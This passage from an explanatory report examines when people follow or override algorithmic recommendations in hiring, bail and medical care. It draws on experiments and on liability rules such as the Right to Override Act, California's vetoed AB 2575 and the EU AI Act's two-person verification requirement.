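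Even these gains depend on people treating 51% very differently from 49%. McLaughlin and Spiess also describe a version in which the extra loss grows gradually with the score. In that version, if Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.5, scores near 50% barely distort the decision, and hiding them makes people less accurate. An organisation that wants to hide uncertain predictions should first find out how its staff react to them.

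The model also implies that once a person can see the full score, an explicit recommendation only distorts the decision. This assumes that the person and the organisation want the same thing. Kentucky's legislature wanted more releases than its judges did, so the recommendation was meant in large part to change how judges weighed the two mistakes.

### A hiring experiment with selective advice

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,083 people recruited online played a hiring game. Each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants and could earn a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was right. They knew which job each applicant wanted. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. The algorithm had only the applicant's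 personality type, from A to E. Either piece of information, used perfectly, was enough to get 76% of the decisions right.

Some people had no advice. The others had one of four algorithms and an explanation of how it worked.

| Algorithm | Advice by personality type | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | Reject A, hire B to E | 76.2% |
| Ordinary, silent when unsure | Reject A, hire D and E, silent on B and C | 78.8% |
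| Targeted | Reject A and E, hire B to D | 81.6% |
| Targeted, silent when unsure | Reject A and E, hire D, silent on B and C | 80.1% |

The ordinary algorithm recommended whatever was best for all applicants of a given type. The targeted algorithm left engineers out of its calculations, on the assumption that people would hire them regardless of its advice. This changed its advice on only one type, E, but it had the best result of all. Withholding advice in some cases seemed to improve the ordinary algorithm's results. It made no significant difference to the targeted algorithm's results, though the average was slightly lower.

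In the preregistration for *An Online Experiment on Compliance to Recommendation Algorithms in a Hiring Task*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023) predicted that the silent version of the targeted algorithm would beat the one that always gave advice, but it did not. A perfectly rational person using the silent version would have made one mistake in 25. Real participants made about five, perhaps because a rule with three possible messages is harder to use, or because they relied on their own judgment when the algorithm was silent. Participants without advice judged erratically and were right 69.5% of the time, but they would have been right 76% of the time if they had hired every engineer and sales applicant and rejected everyone else.

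The published averages give a rough count of good and bad overrides. With the ordinary algorithm, people overrode about 20 recommendations in 100, and their accuracy was almost the same as if they had followed them all, so about 10 overrides were good and 10 were bad. With the targeted algorithm, they overrode about 26 in 100. Following every recommendation would have made them right at most 76% of the time, so at least 16 of those overrides were good and at most 10 were bad.

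This success depended on people feeling free to override the targeted algorithm, which recommended rejecting type-E engineers even though all of them were good. Participants had no boss and knew that the algorithm had no information about the job. A hiring manager who expected trouble for overriding might reject those engineers, so an employer should deal with the responsibility asymmetry before trying such a design.

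### A score, the evidence or silence

Software can avoid recommending an action in at least three ways. In the Nevada sepsis case, it could have shown only a score, such as a 70% chance of sepsis. It could have listed the evidence for giving fluids (low blood pressure) and against (the dialysis catheter). Or it could have shown nothing if its prediction was uncertain.

The score would have left the decision to Adam Hart in principle, but the hospital's protocol would still have called for fluids. The list would have helped a nurse who had missed the catheter, provided the software had a record of it. It would also have given Hart something to cite besides his own judgment. Silence would have helped only if the software's prediction was uncertain, and a prediction made without data on the catheter may have quite high confidence.

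There is little direct evidence on lists of reasons for and against each option, but several studies show what people do with facts or probabilities when nobody tells them what to choose. Kentucky's judges heard about the defendant, the alleged offence and often the risk level, and before the law they required money bail in about two-thirds of cases. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, who saw a probability of disease without a recommended diagnosis, gave it too little weight. The hiring participants who received no advice knew the exact odds for each job but often failed to act on them.

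In all three settings people could use their own judgment, and they often used it badly or cautiously. A list of evidence might work better than a probability alone because users can check each item against the patient or the file. It might also give them more to misread, and a designer can still steer them by choosing which item to list first.

### Scores and silence as hidden recommendations

A common objection is that a score already implies a recommendation, and evidence from Kentucky gives this some support. The law there recommended leniency for both low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but those just below the line between the two were about 10 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision than those just above it. Their scores were nearly the same, so the word "low" seems to have made the difference.

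People can also face blame for going against a prediction. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later killed, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. Albright also quotes a school therapist who asked how anyone could be told that someone is high risk and then just "let them go". Removing the recommended action from the screen would not have reassured that therapist. Showing a plain percentage without a label, a red background or a marked cut-off might put less pressure on people, but that is a guess.

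Users can also draw conclusions from a missing prediction. If the software in the model hid only scores between 50% and 57%, people would learn that a blank screen meant slightly more danger than usual, and they would again have a reason to play safe. Hiding the same range on both sides of 50% avoids this, as long as users know the rule. In a hospital, a sepsis tool that shows nothing when its prediction is uncertain looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. Displaying the uncertainty would be safer, and McLaughlin and Spiess mention a proposed sepsis algorithm that can answer "I don't know".

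### Whether judges override well

Removing recommendations makes the most sense if people decide well when they are free to disagree. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) tested how well bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decide when they can override an algorithm. The algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and judges often released defendants it recommended detaining and detained defendants it recommended releasing.

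Some judges override because they want to release more or fewer people, which is a matter of values, not skill. The researchers removed this difference by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 75 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released miss court or are arrested again. If only 10 of the algorithm's 75 lowest-risk defendants would have done so, the judge released two more people who missed court or were arrested again than the algorithm would have. Because the total released is the same, the judge also detained two more people who would have done neither.

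The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges had similar defendants. To get around the selective labels problem, the researchers used the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what those detained by strict judges would have done if released.

Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% beat the algorithm and treated white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct more equally than it did. Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% figure in the abstract of the later journal version.

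The better judges had similar politics and experience to the rest, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges reacted more strongly when a defendant from another case they had recently heard was arrested for a serious violent crime. They became more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright points out that fear of blame could also explain it, since a judge may expect closer scrutiny after such an arrest. If so, fear of blame made these judges override more, and relieving them of blame might have prevented some of their mistakes.

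All the judges in this city saw the recommendations, so the study can't show what they would have done with a score alone. It does suggest that giving judges more freedom is risky, because people probably override first in the cases where they feel surest, and most of these judges did badly even in those cases. The study also concerns only how well judges rank defendants by risk. A city could trust the algorithm's ranking and still let judges decide how many people to release, which is roughly what a score without a recommendation does.

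A uniform policy would also waste the skill of the judges who beat the algorithm. A court could give them more freedom than their colleagues, but it would have to measure the results of each judge's decisions to find out who they are. Counting overrides would not identify them, because judges who beat the algorithm and judges who did not overrode it about equally often and for similar defendants.

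## Liability and workplace rules for following and overriding

Courts and employers decide what happens to a professional after a mistake, and better software can't change that by itself. Suppose a nurse loses 10 units from a mistake, whether she followed the advice or overrode it. If her hospital also requires a form for every override, which adds a burden of 2 units, and reprimands nurses for mistaken overrides, which adds 5, the override threshold is (15 + 2)/25, or 0.68. Abolishing the form lowers it to 0.60, but lowering it further to 0.50 requires the hospital to change its disciplinary policy too. Nurses will also stop believing responsibility prompts if the hospital reprimands only one kind of mistake.

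Laws and workplace rules could remove the rest of the burden. The need for them depends partly on whether other people really blame professionals more for overriding an algorithm than for following it. Experiments about doctors suggest people do when the algorithm recommends standard treatment, but experiments about judges found no difference.

### How potential jurors rate doctors

In an American malpractice trial, the jury usually decides whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor might have. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how AI advice might affect that judgment. Each of 1,356 US adults read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either followed the advice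 or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the researchers surveyed German doctors as well as laypeople. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average ratings.

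| Who gave the ratings | Standard advice accepted | Standard advice rejected | Nonstandard advice accepted | Nonstandard advice rejected | Effect of following the AI | Effect of standard care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
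| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

A doctor who rejects standard advice both ignores the AI and departs from standard care, and a juror may dislike either. When the advice is nonstandard, the doctor must choose between following the AI and giving standard care. In the 2023 US survey, doctors who followed the AI scored 0.42 points higher on average than those who overrode it, and doctors who gave standard care scored 0.29 points higher than those who didn't. These two effects add up to the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice. With nonstandard advice they partly cancel, leaving a gap of 0.13 points that was not statistically significant.

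This calculation assumes that the two effects add together. If they do, average ratings would be the same for both kinds of advice, and they were, at about 5.1 for both in 2023 and 4.8 for both in 2020. So roughly two-fifths of the apparent penalty for overriding standard advice is a penalty for giving unusual care. A law protecting overrides would leave that part in place, and probably should, since a doctor who gives an unusual dose should have a good reason whether or not software is involved.

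The US pattern held up over time, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the effect of following the AI shrank by about two-thirds. The researchers recruited people differently and changed the wording of the question slightly, so the drop need not mean that attitudes changed, but it does affect how worried a doctor should be. In 2020, people rated the doctor's decision to reject standard advice just below the midpoint of the scale. In 2023, the same decision was rated 4.74, so people leaned toward calling it reasonable even though it had harmed the patient.

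The 248 German doctors were more lenient than either group of laypeople. They rated accepting standard advice significantly higher than rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31), but their ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice did not differ significantly. (The paper misprints their rating for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07.) Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the German doctors, like the US laypeople, cared about both the AI's advice and standard care. But the effect of standard care was not significant among these doctors, and they rated accepting a nonstandard dose as highly as accepting the standard one. The simpler explanation that only following the AI matters fits their answers about as well, and the sample is too small to show which explanation is right.

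The doctor had AI advice in all four stories, so the experiments can't show whether following the AI protects a doctor or overriding it adds blame. A lawmaker would want to know which. Participants also judged a single written case about one cancer drug, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors. The German doctors came from four academic hospitals and may have had little experience as court experts.

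The patient was always harmed, too, so the ratings measure only how a doctor is judged after a mistake. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor also has to consider how likely harm is. A doctor who is very sure that the standard dose would injure a patient should still reject it, and would probably avoid a lawsuit by preventing the injury.

### How the public judges judges

The missing comparison appears in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy asked Americans about blame for a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving crash. In one version, the judge decides alone. In others, an algorithm recommends probation and the judge agrees, or it recommends prison and the judge overrides it. Further versions replace the algorithm with a probation officer or use both.

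The first study combined two samples totaling 2,765 people. On a 100-point scale, people gave the judge who followed the algorithm about 9 points more blame than the judge who decided alone, and the judge who overrode it about 6 points more. Blame did not differ significantly between following and overriding, or between advice from an algorithm and advice from a probation officer. In a second study of 1,423 people, neither following nor overriding the algorithm had a significant effect on blame. People blamed the algorithm when it had wrongly recommended probation, but this didn't reduce the blame they put on the judge.

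This is a fairly demanding test, because overriding should look worst when the algorithm recommended caution and the judge took a risk. Even then, judges who overrode the algorithm were not clearly blamed more. The Kentucky bail judges who became more lenient once the state recommended leniency may have expected the recommendation to protect them from public blame when it would not have. The recommendation could still have changed their decisions, since judges act on the blame they expect.

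People also varied around this average. When the judge overrode the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than people with the least trust did. So a professional's risk may depend on who evaluates the decision. When the judge followed the algorithm, some of the blame seemed to come from people feeling that the judge should have relied more on their own judgment. Ozer and colleagues are cautious about this second finding because other differences between people can easily bias the statistical method behind it.

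The results for doctors and judges may differ because participants in one set of experiments said whether a decision was reasonable, while those in the other said how much blame the judge deserved. The difference may also come from the roles. A malpractice juror has to consider what other doctors would do, and advice from a tool that the hospital uses routinely may count as evidence of that. A judge holds a public office, and many participants commented that judges should make up their own minds. Neither explanation has been tested directly. For now, a legislature has some reason to think that doctors face extra blame for overriding standard advice, but little reason to assume the same of every profession.

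### A federal bill that protects overriding

Senator Edward Markey introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the US Senate in October 2025. The bill would bar employers from punishing clinicians, or staff who decide whether a health plan will cover a treatment, for overriding an AI system. The protection would apply if, in the worker's professional judgment at the time, the override was appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Prohibited punishments would include dismissal, worse work schedules, poor performance reviews and denied promotions.

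Employers would have to tell staff that they can override the software and train them on when and how to do so. Each employer would also need a committee on its AI systems that met every quarter and had at least as many ordinary staff as managers. An employer that violated the ban on punishment could face a civil penalty of up to $76,987, or ten times that for repeat violations. Workers could also sue.

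The bill offers no matching protection to someone who follows the software. Its effect depends on which mistakes the employer already punishes. If a hospital punishes only mistaken overrides, and the punishment adds a loss of 5, the ban lowers the threshold from 0.6 to the neutral 0.5. If the hospital already punishes both mistakes equally, the ban removes only the penalty for mistaken overrides. The loss is then 10 for a mistaken override and 15 for a compliance error, so the threshold falls to 10/25, or 0.4. Nurses at that hospital would have a reason to reject some advice that they thought was probably right.

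Malpractice law still discourages overrides. The bill would not protect anyone from a malpractice or negligence claim over care they provided by overriding AI, so a doctor could keep their job after an override and still lose a lawsuit over it. State medical boards could also still expect doctors to give written reasons for overrides, as their federation's guidance calls for. If an employer's discipline and the risk of a lawsuit each add 5 to the loss from a mistaken override, and neither adds to the loss from a compliance error, the threshold for overriding starts at 20/30, or 0.67. Removing the discipline lowers it only to 0.6.

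Another clause would prohibit employers from sharing "override data" about an identifiable clinician, a term that covers records of following the software as well as overriding it. The clause might reassure staff who fear that managers will rank them by how often they override it. But it could hinder feedback on compliance errors, because someone has to compare a clinician's decisions with the right answers. The bill leaves unclear whether sending clinicians a private report on their own decisions would count as sharing. It lets employers review how well the AI performs, so a hospital could still publish error rates for a department large enough to hide individual results. The ban also has exceptions for informing patients and for legal cases, including malpractice suits.

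### California's attempt to protect both choices

California's AB 2575 was closer to a symmetric rule. Its early text would have barred employers from retaliating against workers for overriding a tool, or for following one that the employer had provided or approved, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, the bill's author, argued that employers press health workers to defer to AI and that the workers then risk blame if they follow wrong advice.

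The legislature changed the bill several times before passing it on 31 August. The legislative tracker GovBuddy reproduces the final text on its page *AB 2575* (2026). The table compares the main clauses of the final text with those in the April version and the federal bill.

| Clause | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 in early April 2026 | AB 2575, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects workers who override | Yes, if they judge it appropriate | Yes, if they judge it appropriate | Yes, if the override is the employer's sole reason for punishing them |
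| Protects workers who follow | No | Yes, for tools the employer provided or approved | Yes, if following is the employer's sole reason for punishing them |
| Stops defendants from escaping liability because a worker failed to override | No | Yes | Yes |
| Requires employers to tell staff they may override | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restricts sharing of individual override records | Yes | No | No |

The word "solely" in the final text limited the bill's protection. A hospital could not have reprimanded a nurse just for overriding the software, but it could still have reprimanded one whose override fell below the accepted standard of care, or one who followed bad advice carelessly. In the threshold formula, the bill would have removed a fixed penalty for overriding and left the penalties for mistakes unchanged. If a hospital investigated every harmful override for carelessness but never investigated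 a harmful decision to follow, staff would still expect more trouble for overriding, and it would be hard to prove that the hospital had punished anyone solely for overriding.

The final text kept a worker's duty to follow the employer's written procedures, but excluded any procedure that required them to defer to the software. In a case like Adam Hart's, a nurse who refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert could have argued that the hospital's protocol amounted to such a requirement. The hospital could have replied that the protocol was a treatment rule for suspected sepsis, whether a person or the software flagged it, and that the nurse had also disobeyed a charge nurse. Both arguments are plausible, so the nurse would have had some protection but could not have been certain of winning.

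### Who pays when a worker fails to override

The other main part of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits against the companies that make AI tools and the hospitals that choose them. Courts sometimes find that a later event, called a superseding cause, breaks the link between a defendant's wrongdoing and the injury. Suppose software recommends a dangerous dose, a nurse gives it, and the patient's family sues the developer. The developer might argue that it is not liable because the nurse should have caught the error. AB 2575 would have banned that defence. California already stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, and the bill would also have stopped them from shifting all the blame to the worker. National Nurses United (2026), a union that supported the bill, described this as a way to keep companies from scapegoating health workers.

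Under the ban, a developer could still have presented evidence that the nurse was partly at fault, and a jury might then have assigned the nurse 70% of the blame and the developer 30%. The developer could also have shown that it had taken reasonable precautions, such as clearly warning the hospital about the tool's limits. The ban did not apply to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians.

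This clause would have treated workers more fairly after an accident. But like the message in Liu and Wu's experiment that responsibility was shared, it might also have made them slightly less willing to override, because they would have faced lighter consequences for following dangerous advice. This wouldn't justify releasing developers from liability, since they can fix the software for every patient at once, while a nurse can catch only one error at a time, and greater liability gives developers a reason to fix it.

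### The opposition and the veto

Groups representing hospitals, health plans and physicians opposed AB 2575, while the California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored it. Doctors' groups may have opposed the bill's right to override because many doctors run practices that employ other clinicians and choose the software, so they could have been sued under the bill as well as protected by it.

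California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) argued that clinicians already have full authority over care decisions. They may have it formally, but Hart's charge nurse told him to give the fluids even though he had a clinical reason to refuse. The coalition's main letter, California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), warned that workers could override software without review or supervision, and that a hospital could face liability for disciplining someone over a harmful override.

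The final text addresses part of this objection because it preserved the duty to meet the standard of care and let employers cite a breach of that standard as their reason for acting. The letter is dated 18 August, and the Senate amended the bill three more times that month. Still, a hospital might have hesitated to correct a careless override if each correction could lead to a complaint with the Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment laws. The letter also included an objection to requirements to give staff detailed information about each tool, but legislators removed those requirements before the final vote.

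Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy and CalMatters, 2026). According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), which links to the governor's official message, Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. The message did not discuss the ban on the superseding-cause defence, so Newsom's view of that clause is unknown.

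The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated the governor's objection, since the final text stated that the Commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. In practice, the Commissioner would have found that decision difficult to avoid. If a hospital said it had disciplined a nurse because the override was dangerous, the Commissioner would have had to decide whether this was the real reason, and the obvious way to check would be to assess whether the override was dangerous. A future bill could send that question to a panel of clinicians or the licensing board and leave the Commissioner to decide the employment dispute. This would be slower, and a nurse waiting for the panel might need temporary protection from dismissal.

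On the same day, Newsom signed a related bill, AB 1979, which CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) lists as chapter 854 of the year's statutes. As Nonalgorithmic explains, it requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care. It does not include AB 2575's protection against retaliation, so California clinicians have no specific remedy if a hospital punishes them for using that judgment.

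### A European rule that makes following harder

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to get extra confirmation to follow the output of one kind of system, but not to ignore it. Article 14 covers high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, which can identify a person from a distance by comparing a face or another physical feature with a database. An organisation may act on a match only after at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

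The rule makes sense if acting on a false match does much more harm than missing a true one. The face-matching experiment described earlier gives a rough idea of what a second check might achieve. People who saw the software's verdict from the start accepted 28% of wrong verdicts and rejected 6% of right ones. If two people checked each match and made their mistakes independently, about 8% of false matches would get past both checkers (0.28 × 0.28), but about 12% of true matches would be rejected by at least one.

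| Errors per 100 matches (illustration) | One checker | Two checkers who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 matches are false | 5.6 false accepted + 4.8 true rejected = 10.4 | 1.6 + 9.3 = 10.9 |
| 50 matches are false | 14.0 + 3.0 = 17.0 | 3.9 + 5.8 = 9.7 |

On these figures, the second check reduces total errors when more than about 22% of the software's matches are false. When fewer are false, it slightly increases total errors, but the organisation still wrongly identifies fewer people. The real benefit would be smaller, because if one checker wrongly accepts a match, another is likely to do the same. It would shrink further if the second person could see that the first had already said yes, so the requirement to check "separately" matters.

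The Act exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person requirement if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large gap, because a false match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

This requirement may not apply to anyone yet. Its original start date under the Act was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this group of high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

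### Whether such rules change what people do

A search found no study that measured how often professionals override algorithms before and after a rule of this kind. There has been little to study, since AB 2575 never took effect and the Right to Override Act is only a proposal. The juror and judge experiments don't show whether such rules change what professionals decide, because they measured how outsiders react to a decision.

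Related evidence suggests that official rules and scrutiny can affect decisions. The Kentucky law changed judges' decisions, but it added a recommendation and did not protect judges who rejected it. In Almog's experiment, people adopted less of an AI's advice when they expected someone to review how often they had adopted it. Neither result shows that promising not to punish people for overriding advice would make them more willing to override it, let alone that they would override the right recommendations.

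A promise may also have less effect than a threat. Staff have to know about the promise and believe it, and a nurse who has seen a colleague reprimanded may trust that memory more than a new policy. Tacconelli and colleagues note that doctors don't mechanically track their legal risk, and that malpractice law may influence them indirectly through hospital policies and insurers' advice. If so, a change in the law could take years to affect bedside care, and a hospital's own rule might work sooner.

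A hospital group could test this without a change in the law. It could promise in writing to review harmful decisions the same way whether staff followed or overrode the software, and introduce the promise at its hospitals in random order over a year or two. Researchers would count compliance errors and mistaken overrides at each hospital before and after the change. They would also need to ask staff whether they believed the promise, because a null result could mean either that blame hadn't been influencing decisions or that staff didn't trust the hospital to keep the promise.
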